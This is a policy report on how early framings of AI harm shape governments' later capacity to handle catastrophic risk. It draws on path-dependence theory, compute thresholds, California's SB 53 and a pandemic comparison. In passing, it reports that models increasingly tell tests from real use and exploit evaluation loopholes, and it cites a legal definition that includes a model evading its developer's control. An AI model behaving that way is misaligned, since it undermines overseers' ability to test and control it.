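# How a jurisdiction's first framing of AI harm shapes its later capacity to handle catastrophic risk

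## First framings, catastrophic risk and what counts as capacity

Governments began making policy on artificial intelligence in earnest in the second half of the 2010s, and most of them started with harms that people could already see. Employers were using software to sort job applicants, companies were basing decisions on personal data, and social media platforms were using algorithms to choose what their users read. Officials responded with ethics guidelines, audits of hiring tools, controls on recommendation algorithms and their first advisory bodies on AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year, many of the same governments were discussing whether AI models might help someone build a biological weapon or might act outside their operators' control.

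Jurisdictions came to the discussion of catastrophic risk with the laws, staff and habits of their earlier work on AI harm, and early choices can shape an institution for years (political scientists call this path dependence). A regulator that knows how to audit a hiring tool may have a head start in dealing with a dangerous model because it already has lawyers, inspectors and a statute, but it may also keep looking for the kind of harm it knows.

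### Why the two jobs differ

A simple American example of the older job is the case against iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In September 2023 the EEOC (2023), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, announced that the company would pay $365,000 to settle a claim that its software had automatically rejected more than 200 older applicants. The alleged cut-offs were 55 for women and 60 for men. K-12 Dive reported that one applicant gave her real date of birth and was rejected immediately. About a day later she reapplied with a more recent date and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview. iTutorGroup denied the allegations.

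The law firm Seyfarth pointed out that the complaint never mentioned AI and described only an age filter. The case therefore shows little about how hard it is to find bias in a system that has learned its own patterns. It is more useful for showing that bias turns up in a known use, among people an investigator can count, once the tool is in use.

Detecting subtler bias requires statistics, which New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) made compulsory. An independent auditor must test automated hiring tools for disparate impact, meaning a lower success rate for one group than for another. New York City's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* sets out the method. For each category of sex and race, the auditor divides the number of people selected by the number who applied to get a selection rate, then divides that rate by the highest category's rate to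 get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, the selection rates are 48% and 47%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.979, close to parity. An employer may not use a tool whose last audit is more than a year old, so some checking comes before use. But the auditor normally works from historical data on people the tool has already sorted.

A model's knowledge of biology leaves no such records to audit in time. Britain's AI Security Institute is an AI safety institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI models, usually without regulatory powers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute found that models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, on writing laboratory protocols and on troubleshooting experiments, where the best systems were up to 90% ahead. According to the UK government's *Inaugural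 report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models also help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously out of their reach. Those results date from December 2025, and models have improved a good deal since.

All of these abilities have both harmless and harmful uses. The same advice helps a student whose cell culture has died and a person trying to grow something lethal. A government that waits for data on actual use will learn of the lethal case only after it has happened. This explains the interest in pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release.

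Such tests give a less definite answer than an impact ratio. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of a 2023 intergovernmental summit, describes several companies that added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such a finding is an estimate about future users. These estimates are also getting harder to make, since models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

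The two jobs overlap. A biased language model carries its bias into every product built on it, and attackers already use AI in cyberattacks, which investigators can study afterwards like any other crime. Still, the subjects have diverged enough that Bengio and colleagues left bias, privacy and copyright out of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, though the 2025 edition covered all three.

### Catastrophic risk and frontier models

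Catastrophic risk, in the broad sense, is the risk of very large and hard-to-reverse harm from AI, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over a system. Legislators need a narrower definition. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI developers, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act equivalent to a serious crime.

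California's definition does not require the harm to be hard to reverse, so it covers events that the broad definition excludes. Its limit to a "single incident" is a bigger difference from the older agenda. For example, the law would not cover a hiring tool that turned away a million qualified people over ten years, even though the harm would be very large.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current ability. Ability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers have instead used computing power, measured by the number of arithmetic operations performed in training. The European Union's AI Act places extra safety duties on the most capable models, which it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations. According to Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, this was reportedly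 a compromise between camps that wanted 10²⁴ and 10²⁶. California chose 10²⁶ and included later fine-tuning in the count.

Training compute is becoming a less reliable proxy for a model's capability. When officials drafted the AI Act, the initial training run took 90 to 99% of all training compute, and more compute fairly reliably meant a more capable model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes how developers have since come to rely on other methods, such as distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and extra training in reasoning. By December 2026, Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A forum user, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's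 Shortform*, relayed a clarification that the figure includes the later training stages, which California also counts. Some models at the frontier therefore fall below the compute threshold for "frontier models" in Californian law. Legislators had anticipated something like this and required a state department to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to change the definition.

### A rule for identifying the first framing

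A jurisdiction's first framing is the kind of harm that officials designed its first substantial AI laws, guidelines and bodies to address. The term is easy to apply circularly. Someone who already knows which governments coped well with frontier models can search all the governments' early papers, pick out a paragraph about safety from the successful ones and a paragraph about bias from the others, and conclude that framing explains the difference.

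A mechanical rule for identifying the first framing gives some protection. Under this rule, a jurisdiction's first framing comes from the first binding rule that the national authorities (or the EU's) wrote specifically for AI and brought into force before the end of 2022. If there was none, it comes from the first national framework on AI that named harms to prevent. The remit of the first body created for AI also counts. The cut-off is the same for every jurisdiction and falls just after the release of ChatGPT, when the agenda changed almost everywhere at once. It excludes the AI safety institutes, which date from 2023 onwards, and the final text of the AI Act, to which negotiators had added the systemic-risk category.

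General laws that happen to reach AI do not count as first framings. If they did, data protection law would decide almost every case, and it is poor evidence of how a jurisdiction first framed AI harm. The UK government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 noted that Britain's data protection regime was technology neutral, that it was not intended to govern AI comprehensively, and that many AI systems use no personal data at all.

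*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) is the source for much of the European and British history in the table. Chun and colleagues cover the American and Chinese rules. The Singaporean entries are based on the Singapore government's 2019 framework.

| Jurisdiction | First AI rule or framework | First dedicated body | First framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI strategy and Coordinated Plan, 2018 (not binding) | High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2018 | Fundamental rights and data protection; product safety joins them in the draft AI Act of 2021 |
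| United Kingdom | National AI Strategy, 2021 (not binding) | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2018 | Bias, unfairness and weak accountability |
| United States | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, 2022 (not binding) | National Security Commission on AI, 2018 (temporary, advisory) | Discrimination and privacy in the framework; security and competition in the commission |
| China | Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force March 2022 (binding) | National expert committee on AI governance, 2019 (advisory) | Online content and public opinion, with protection for users and workers |
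| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework, 2019 (voluntary) | Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, 2018 | Loss of consumer and business trust in automated decisions |

### Where the rule strains

The British entry simplifies the document behind it. The government listed fairness, bias and accountability as the leading concerns, but a few pages later it wrote that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system as able as a person across most tasks that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The tenth and last action in the same chapter was to work with defence officials and researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". Officials also warned that AI regulation might become "framed narrowly" around existing regimes such as data protection, which is close to the worry about early framings.

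Ritchie and colleagues trace British concern about catastrophic risk to about 2012, when the London company DeepMind was beginning to produce striking results. Regulators and legislators mostly knew of this concern but set it aside. In 2018 a House of Lords committee reported that it had discussed superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

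The rule still codes Britain under bias, because a first framing concerns the harms that officials built something to address. In 2021 the government had promised to coordinate work on severe risks across departments, but no regulator or law was dedicated to them. If Britain moved quickly in 2023, part of the reason may be that some people in government had been thinking about these risks for years, which a table of first framings will not show.

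The American entry, civil rights, is the weakest of the five. There was no binding federal rule for AI, and state and city laws addressed different problems. California's 2018 law required bots to identify themselves online, while New York City's targeted biased hiring. The White House's 2020 guidance to federal agencies could also count as a first framework, and its drafters worried at least as much about hampering innovation as about harm. The first dedicated body was a commission that Congress set up to study national security and competition with rivals such as China. It reported in 2021 and closed. Calling the first American framing one of civil rights is a judgement about which of these led to the most rules and enforcement, and a reader who gave more weight to the commission could fairly disagree.

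Other jurisdictions are hard to classify because their first framings were mixed. Chun and colleagues describe the AI Act as a product-safety law to which the European Parliament added a fundamental-rights agenda. China's expert committee asked in 2019 that AI be safe and controllable, which could cover much more than online content, but the binding rules of 2022 applied to recommendation algorithms. Singapore's framework was partly an economic document, since businesses adopt what their customers trust. The rule also covers only published texts, so it misses whatever defence and intelligence agencies were doing about AI before 2023.

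### What counts as capacity

Capacity is what a government can actually do about a risk. A law with nobody to enforce it adds little capacity, and so does an expert team that companies are free to ignore. This report divides capacity into five components, each tied to some fact that an outsider could check.

Authorities need legislation to compel companies to act, because companies can lawfully decline a voluntary request. Evidence of this power is a legal duty backed by a penalty and, better still, a case in which an authority has used it. California has such a duty. Under Senate Bill 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic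 risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. These duties give authorities information, but the office cannot test a model itself or hold back a release. Ritchie and colleagues found that, as of July 2025, Britain had no binding law on frontier developers, although the Labour Party had promised one in its 2024 manifesto.

Results that government staff have produced themselves are evidence of technical skill. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of government-led testing across cyber security, biology, chemistry and autonomous behaviour, which is stronger evidence of skill than a summary of companies' own safety reports would be. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a government testing body had sounded to him bound to go badly wrong, but that the British one began large-scale tests as soon as it had access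 to a model. Anthropic was among the companies giving access, so Clark was well placed to judge the work but also had a reason to be polite about it. However, a 2022 study by the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science, found that Britain's ordinary regulators were short of AI expertise and resources.

Funding is the easiest component of capacity to observe and perhaps the easiest to misread. The relevant evidence is a budget line reserved for the work over several years. Britain's £100 million for its institute far exceeded what the EU and the United States gave their equivalents. But the government first announced that sum for a taskforce meant to build national AI capability and encourage adoption, and only later turned the taskforce towards safety. The comparison with companies is more sobering. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, remarked that some of those he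 dealt with were outspending the whole British state on innovation.

Information means what a government can learn about a model beyond what its developer chooses to publish. Signs of this capacity include access to models before release and a working channel for incident reports. Those who see evidence may not be free to share it, however. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators stated their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Californian law similarly lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, provided they keep the full version for five years. It also exempts the incident reports they file from the state's public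 records law, so officials may know a good deal that legislators and voters do not.

The last component, independence and durability, is whether a body can reach an unwelcome finding and survive. One indicator is legal form. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most advanced systems to report their training runs and safety tests to the federal government, but his successor revoked it. A statute is harder to undo, though it does not guarantee independence or durability.

 

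The Competition and Markets Authority, a British regulator, has a firm legal basis, yet the government replaced its chair in January 2025 after finding its plans to promote growth insufficient. Britain's AI safety institute had no statutory basis, yet it survived the 2024 change of government with official support for its testing. A record of surviving a new government, or of publishing something that ministers or companies disliked, is therefore better evidence of capacity than the founding document alone.

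## How an early choice can shape an institution for years

A first framing can affect a government's later capacity only if decisions from, say, 2019 still influence officials in 2026. They would have that influence through path dependence, in which early steps make some later steps easier or more likely and others harder or less likely.

The width of railway track is a standard example. More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, a width that the economic historian Puffert, in *Path dependence*, traces to horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. The engineer George Stephenson had worked with the carts' tramways and kept their width for his railways. Most engineers would have preferred a broader track, but each new line had to connect with its neighbours. Track and wheels also wear out at different times, so every replacement had to fit whatever was still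 in use. As a result, the width has outlasted Stephenson's equipment.

Writers also use "path dependence" more loosely. *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence* lists meanings ranging from the claim that history matters to lock-in, the strong form, in which leaving the early path becomes too difficult to attempt. The political scientist Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, prefers a narrow sense, in which each step along a path raises the probability of further steps along it. The narrow sense is the useful one here because the loose one applies to every government.

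### Early leads and later shocks

Pierson illustrates the idea with a Pólya urn, a random process that mathematicians use to study self-reinforcement. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. A second red raises the chance to 3/4.

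The share of red balls settles down after many draws, because one more ball hardly changes a full urn. Before the first draw, every long-run share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A red first draw makes high shares more likely, because an urn heading for 80% red is four times as likely to begin with a red draw as an urn heading for 20%. The probability density of a long-run share *x* becomes 2*x*, so the average long-run share is the integral of 2*x*² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. The probability that red ends up above one half rises from 1/2 to 1 − (1/2)², or 3/4, which leaves blue a one in four chance of a majority.

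On average, a draw leaves the red share unchanged. From two red and one blue, the next draw takes the red share to 3/4 with probability 2/3 and to 1/2 with probability 1/3, which averages 2/3. This makes the effect of an outside shock easy to calculate. Suppose the urn has reached eight red and four blue. Red's expected long-run share is still 2/3, though its chance of a majority has grown to about 89%. If someone then adds 12 blue balls, red has 8 of the 24 balls, its expected share drops to 1/3, and its chance of a majority falls to about 5%. If the urn had held 800 red and 400 blue, the same 12 balls would have lowered the expected share only from 66.7% to 66.0%.

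How far the release of ChatGPT could shift a jurisdiction's first framing of AI harm depended on how many statutes, trained staff and working routines already supported that framing. By the end of 2022, none of the five jurisdictions had more than a few years of policy written specifically for AI. If only that policy counts, the first framings should have been fairly easy to overturn. They would have been harder to overturn if earlier work also counts, because officials wrote those policies by drawing on decades of data protection law, product safety law or internet control. Much of the disagreement about early framings is about how much institutional support they already had.

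### When a path becomes hard to leave

In a Pólya urn, any mixture of colours can turn out to be stable, but Pierson remarks that many social processes probably have only a couple of end states. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models how one option can drive out the other. In Puffert's numerical example of the model, some adopters initially value technique A at 10 and technique B at 8, and others value them the other way round. Each technique gains one point for every ten people who have already adopted it. While the two are roughly level, people choose their favourite. Once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, even people who initially preferred B get more from A, so nobody chooses B again.

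Arthur also showed that the worse option can win. In this version, everyone initially values A at 10 and B at 4, but B gains three points for every ten adoptions and A gains one. After 90 adoptions each, B would be worth 31 and A 19. But nobody adopts B, because each newcomer picks the option that is worth more at the time, which is always A. A government faces a somewhat similar choice when it decides between an audit rule that it can enforce next year and a testing laboratory that needs five years to become good.

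Arthur named four conditions that produce increasing returns: high set-up costs, learning through use, gains from doing what others do, and a wish to back the likely winner. Pierson finds all four in political institutions. For example, a new regulator is expensive to set up, its staff improve with practice, and companies organize their compliance departments around it.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that wasteful lock-in is common. If an alternative is better in the long run and people can foresee it, its owner can sell it cheaply at first and recover the money later. They argued that if nobody could have foreseen it, it is unfair to call the outcome inefficient. Pierson answered that this market remedy barely exists in politics. A failing regulator does not lose customers to a rival agency, and officials have no prices by which to judge their performance. Elected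 politicians who change course bear the burden of switching, while the benefits usually go to a successor. When an adviser urged David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security, Stockman declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem in [the year] 2010". Legislators also deliberately make laws hard to repeal, because their opponents may win the next election.

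Foresight still matters in judging early AI policy. In 2018 few governments had good grounds to expect that within a decade a model could troubleshoot a virology experiment. An early focus on bias may have been sensible and may still have made later work harder. Pierson also separates the question of whether anyone could have chosen better, which mainly interests policymakers, from the historian's question of what caused what.

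Governments do have one advantage over markets in that they can order everyone to change at once. Pierson gives the example of Britain's move to the metric system, but he considers it a modest one because the switch itself was cheap and the main difficulty was getting people to switch together.

### Was the first framing really a choice?

*Path dependency and contingency* (2012) quotes at length the sociologist James Mahoney, who sets a stricter test. Under his test, a process is path-dependent only if it is highly sensitive to its early events, inertia takes over afterwards, and the early events are contingent, meaning that earlier conditions do not explain them.

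A jurisdiction's first framing of AI harm may not have shaped its later policy. The EU's early interest in fundamental rights could have come from its long experience with rights and data protection law, and China's interest in online content from an older system of internet control. If so, the same legal and political tradition could explain both a jurisdiction's first framing and what it later did about frontier models. In that case, a different first framing would have made little difference.

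Political scientists make a similar argument about critical junctures, short periods when institutions are unusually open to change. Capoccia writes in *Critical Junctures* that some scholars look mainly at conditions before the juncture. In their accounts, a common shock magnifies existing differences between countries. ChatGPT's arrival fits this description well, since it reached governments everywhere within weeks. Other scholars, including Capoccia, give more weight to the decisions people made while the outcome was open. They try to establish who the key decision-makers were, which options they really had, how close they came to choosing differently, and what would probably have followed if they had.

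Capoccia also counts near misses, where decision-makers considered a change and narrowly rejected it. This is useful for studying AI policy because a bill that nearly passed leaves no agency or statute behind, so researchers who compare only what exists in 2026 can't distinguish a near miss from no attempt.

Early events can also lead an institution away from its first approach. Mahoney distinguishes self-reinforcing sequences from reactive ones, in which each event causes the next without simply repeating a pattern. A first law that works badly, for example, may discredit its approach and lead lawmakers to adopt a different one. The early choice would still have mattered a great deal, but a theory based only on self-reinforcement would not explain its effect.

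### Layering, conversion and drift

Institutions keep changing even on a firmly established path. Pierson calls this "bounded change". In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), Mahoney and Thelen describe four main forms. The simplest is displacement, where new rules replace the old. The other three leave the old rules in place.

Layering means adding new rules or bodies while keeping the old ones. Mahoney and Thelen's example is a school system that keeps its neighbourhood schools but adds vouchers, which may gradually undermine the way those schools raise money. Similarly, legislators could add a chapter on dangerous models to an AI law written for hiring tools.

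Conversion means turning an existing rule or body to a new purpose. The YMCA did this over several decades as it moved from a mainly religious mission to general community work. Drift happens when people leave a rule as it is and its effect changes because the world has changed. In Japan, the governing Liberal Democratic Party was slow to reassign parliamentary seats as voters moved to the cities, so the old map gave rural districts more and more weight. Fixed compute thresholds for frontier models can drift in the same way, and California's yearly review is meant to catch this.

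In Mahoney and Thelen's account, how an institution changes depends on whether defenders of the old rules can block change and how much discretion the rules leave to those who apply them. When defenders can block change, layering is more likely if the rules are tight, and drift is more likely if they are loose. When defenders are weak, reformers tend to replace tight rules outright and convert loose ones.

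Conversion can turn a weak agency into a strong one. The EEOC, the American employment discrimination agency that settled with iTutorGroup, began as a compromise in the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Congress kept it weak more or less by design. But its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and judges read the law broadly. Mahoney and Thelen, drawing on research by Robert Lieberman, describe the result as one of the strongest affirmative action regimes anywhere. The EEOC's officials grew stronger within their original subject, however. Moving an agency to a different kind of harm is harder, because experience with discrimination law, for example, teaches officials little about pathogens.

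### How a problem finds its office

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones describe an earlier step, in which the way people define a problem helps decide which body handles it. Their best-known case is civilian nuclear power in the United States. In the 1950s most Americans associated it with progress and cheap energy, and a small circle around the Atomic Energy Commission and one congressional committee controlled policy. Critics later presented it as a danger to health and the environment, which gave courts, state regulators and other committees a reason to get involved, and the small circle lost control.

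AI harm divides up in much the same way. Unfair rejection by hiring software is a matter for an employment regulator, and a manipulative news feed is one for an internet regulator. A model that helps someone culture a pathogen concerns health and security officials, who may never have dealt with either of the other problems. The nuclear case suggests that a new description can move an issue to different offices within a few years, faster than the railway example would suggest. But those offices have their own habits, and a security ministry, for example, may be better at keeping secrets than at publishing test results.

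### Four channels from framing to capacity

In *Foundations for the future*, the policy researcher Stix (2021) applied this literature to AI more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. She predicted that the make-up of the first AI institutions would "constrain or catalyse" later approaches to governance. She argued that institutions are hard to change once they exist, and that governments facing a surprise often use the bodies and texts they already have because building new ones takes longer. Even experts could not agree on where AI was heading, so nobody could design the first institutions around the problems they would eventually face.

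This warning has aged well, but it is hard to prove wrong as a prediction, because an institution that hindered later work and one that helped would both confirm it. Stix is more specific. She describes institutions that coordinate the efforts of others, analyse information, develop policy or investigate compliance, and notes that much depends on whether an investigator can demand a company's internal documents or must rely on public information. The power to demand documents would be useful against almost any AI harm, so an early institution's powers may matter more than the harm it was set up to address.

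To test her prediction, we need to know how the framing in a policy document would change what a government can do. It can do so in at least four ways.

Legal definitions are the most direct way an early choice can shape an institution. Drafters with a particular harm in mind define the products that cause it, such as tools for screening job applicants. They attach duties to those products and give an authority power over whoever sells or uses them. When a general-purpose model with no fixed use later appears, the authority can act only if someone can fit the model under the old definition or persuade legislators to amend it. In New York City, for instance, the role of bias auditors does not include testing whether a hiring tool's underlying model can provide information about toxins.

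Hiring shapes an agency more slowly. An agency responsible for regulating bias recruits lawyers and statisticians, who write the guidance, train their successors and draw up the next job advertisement. Pierson notes that people invest in the specialised skills an institution rewards, and that they tend to absorb information that fits their "mental maps" of a subject and filter out the rest. In the economist Paul David's account, typists' skills helped keep the QWERTY keyboard standard. Typing schools first taught eight-finger typing on QWERTY, offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned whatever the offices had bought. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that the rival Dvorak keyboard was at most 2 to 6% more efficient, too little to repay the cost of retraining. Puffert considers it unsettled whether suppliers of other keyboards could have trained enough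 typists at the start. An agency full of discrimination lawyers may likewise have stayed that way because it could not change course, or because those lawyers suited its actual workload.

Early rules also create groups with an interest in keeping them. A compulsory audit gives auditing firms a market, and campaigners who fought for it gain a law to defend. Companies that have paid to comply would rather not pay again to meet different rules. Such groups tend to last once organised. Pierson cites a count by Theda Skocpol of American associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population (half that for men's or women's groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades. These groups could still support work on catastrophic risk. An auditing firm might see frontier models as a new line of business, and civil rights campaigners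 might want stronger powers over the same companies. But they might also fear, with some reason, that the new agenda will take money and attention away from theirs.

Finally, officials learn mostly about the things they collect data on. A regulator concerned with hiring collects selection rates by sex and race, and one concerned with online content collects complaints and takedown figures. These figures go into annual reports, which shape the next budget, which then funds more collection of the same data. Neither regulator has a place to record that a model behaved strangely in a company's laboratory. Stix describes a related difficulty, which is that whoever commissions an analysis can narrow it, perhaps unintentionally, by how they phrase the question.

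A government may have no model testers simply because it has no money, so a lack of capacity is weak evidence that an early choice shaped the institution. The evidence has to address how that choice affected later capacity.

| Channel | Evidence that it is at work | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal definitions | Officials know of a dangerous model but cannot act because it falls outside the statute's categories | Officials use an existing power on a frontier model, or legislators widen the definition within months |
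| Hiring and expertise | Recruitment stays within the early specialisms long after 2022, although money for other staff is available | A government quickly recruits frontier specialists, or early staff retrain and run the tests themselves |
| Groups with a stake | Beneficiaries of the early rules lobby against giving money or authority to work on severe risks | The same groups support the new work, or it grows without a fight |
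| Information | Officials learn of a severe incident from the press because their reporting forms cover only the early harms | A reporting system designed for the early harms delivers the first warning of a severe one |

### Two countries that prepared for a pandemic

Catastrophic AI harm has no track record to check these ideas against, but pandemics allow a comparison between two countries that had prepared for different diseases before Covid-19.

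The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had written the government's only pandemic strategy in 2011 with influenza in mind, two years after a swine flu outbreak that turned out milder than many had feared. They concentrated on coping with a disease once it had spread and gave little thought to stopping it. Britain had stockpiled antiviral drugs for influenza, which did not work against a coronavirus. In March 2020 officials stopped testing people with mild symptoms in the community, partly because they had too few tests.

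South Korea had prepared differently, after an outbreak of MERS, which like Covid-19 is caused by a coronavirus. A traveller brought the disease home in 2015, and it spread through hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. The public blamed the government for a slow and secretive response. Legislators and officials then strengthened the disease control agency, created a fast route for approving diagnostic tests in an emergency and gave contact tracers wider access to location and payment records. Regulators used the fast route on 4 February 2020, when the country had fewer than 20 confirmed cases of Covid-19. By the end of the year South Korea had recorded about 900 deaths from Covid-19 and Britain more than 70,000.

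Britain and South Korea differed partly in what they had learned from earlier outbreaks. Swine flu passed without a disaster, so British planners had little reason to question their assumptions and built each round of influenza planning on the last. MERS embarrassed the South Korean government, which changed course. In Mahoney's terms, Britain followed a self-reinforcing sequence and South Korea a reactive one.

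In 2016, British officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, in Exercise Alice. The exercise raised the need for plans on quarantine and contact tracing, but the main strategy did not change. The inquiry also found that groupthink had affected expert advice and that advisers had too little freedom to dissent, findings that look much like Pierson's account of mental maps. A government can therefore receive the right warning and still act on the old framing. Likewise, passing mentions of catastrophic risk in later papers on AI do not amount to preparation.

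The countries had also built different tools. Laboratories, approval procedures and tracing teams help against many infections, while an antiviral stockpile helps against few. This supports the suggestion that an early institution's tools matter more than its topic. For AI, the closest equivalents to the broadly useful tools would be a power to demand information from developers, staff who can test a model themselves and a working channel for incident reports. A template for calculating impact ratios is more like the stockpile, because it applies to few kinds of harm.

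But South Korea was also lucky that Covid-19 resembled MERS. Both diseases are caused by coronaviruses, so the country's officials had prepared for something similar. Influenza spreads from person to person faster than Covid-19 did in 2020, so an influenza pandemic would have left less time for tracing, and Britain's antivirals would have been useful. The comparison therefore can't fully show how much of South Korea's success came from good general preparation and how much from a fortunate guess. The gap in deaths also reflects differences in travel patterns, mask-wearing and the number of infections that arrived in the first weeks.

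The analogy with AI is loose in other ways too. A virus behaves the same way in a laboratory as outside it, but some models can distinguish a test from real use and may behave differently. Public health officials can take samples from patients without asking a manufacturer, but a government needs the developer's cooperation or a law to examine an unreleased model. South Korea's reforms also followed 38 deaths. A government that waits for an equally clear AI failure may face a much larger one, or may not see one until it is too late to reform.

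Influenza resembles Covid-19 much more than hiring bias resembles biological weapons, so early AI work is less likely to supply tools that can be reused for catastrophic risk. It may also be less likely to create false comfort. British ministers could believe they had a pandemic plan because they had one with "pandemic" in the title. Ministers are unlikely to mistake an audit of recruitment software for a defence against engineered viruses, though they could more easily make that mistake with a broad statute called an AI Act.

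## Three views: early framing hindered, helped or hardly mattered

There are three main views of how governments' early work on bias, privacy and online content affected their capacity to deal with catastrophic risk. On the hindrance view, this work left them with laws and staff suited to a different problem. On the head-start view, it gave them laws and staff they could reuse. On the outside-causes view, any such help or hindrance mattered less than where AI companies had their laboratories, how much money a government could spend, who won elections, and which shocks occurred and when. Few writers hold any of these views in a pure form, and several give arguments for more than one.

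### Rules for uses, and risks that looked hypothetical

The case for hindrance begins with an early, seemingly sensible decision to regulate how people used AI. The same technique can filter spam or reject job applicants, and the second use needs far more supervision. In a July 2022 policy paper that Ritchie and colleagues quote, the British government wrote that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". It also asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". A regulator following that advice would have had little reason to study whether a future model could help someone grow a pathogen. That danger was severe but still hypothetical, and the guidance grouped hypothetical risks with low ones.

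*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes a related argument about the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems by intended use. According to the paper, the Act also tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into service, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility falls to people in clearly separate roles. These assumptions fit a medical scanner well but are a poor fit for an AI agent, which carries out long tasks by choosing its own steps, because the agent's risks depend on what the user asks for and which other software it can reach.

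*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) gave an early warning that AI policy was still flexible but would become more rigid as framings, public perceptions and interests settled, and that particular framings could lock in path dependencies. Stix was then coordinating the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, the EU's first body dedicated to AI, so she saw one framing settle up close.

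One objection to the hindrance view is that legislators can amend a law, as the EU's did when they added the rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act. Supporters of the view reply that late additions leave gaps. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) offers an example. ESM3 is a biological AI model, and according to the paper, releasing such a model could make it easier to develop biological weapons. If the Act classed ESM3 as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, its provider would have to assess and reduce that danger, for instance by limiting who can use the model. The paper concludes that ESM3 does not seem to fit the category, partly because the Act's wording is ambiguous and partly because the Commission interprets it narrowly in its guidelines.

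This is weaker evidence that the early framing hindered the EU than it looks. ESM3 falls outside a category that negotiators added after the first framing, when general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT had become the main worry, so the gap comes at least partly from the new framing. The guidelines are non-binding, and the Commission could correct part of the problem without amending the Act.

### What official texts mean by "safety"

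Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked for lasting differences in the language of official documents. The EU, the United States and China all talk about AI safety, but their rules differ greatly. Guo and Zhang argue that this is because each government translates a general threat into the kind of problem its institutions already know how to handle. They call the settled habits and assumptions behind this "institutional logics".

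They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. After joining phrases such as "high risk" into single terms, they moved a window 15 terms wide along each set of texts and recorded which terms appeared together. They then scored each pair by normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = log[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] / −log P(x, y)

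Here P(x) is the share of windows containing term x, and P(x, y) is the share containing both terms. A score of 1 means two terms always appear together, and 0 means they do so no more often than by chance. Guo and Zhang also calculated eigenvector centrality, which is high for terms linked to other well-linked terms. They treated it as a sign of where a government exercises its power.

| Texts | Closest neighbours of "safety" (NPMI) | Terms with high eigenvector centrality | Guo and Zhang's reading |
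|---|---|---|---|
| EU | health (0.52), security (0.32) | conformity assessment, notified body, quality management | AI is a product to certify |
| US | robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | education, employment, finance | AI is a system to make reliable, sector by sector |
| China | stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23), rights and interests (0.23) | generated content, labelling | AI is infrastructure to keep stable |

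Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under the same name, so agreement on principles will not produce compatible rules. The worry on the hindrance view is that officials could sign a declaration on AI safety at a summit, then return home and check products for health hazards or posts for their effect on public order.

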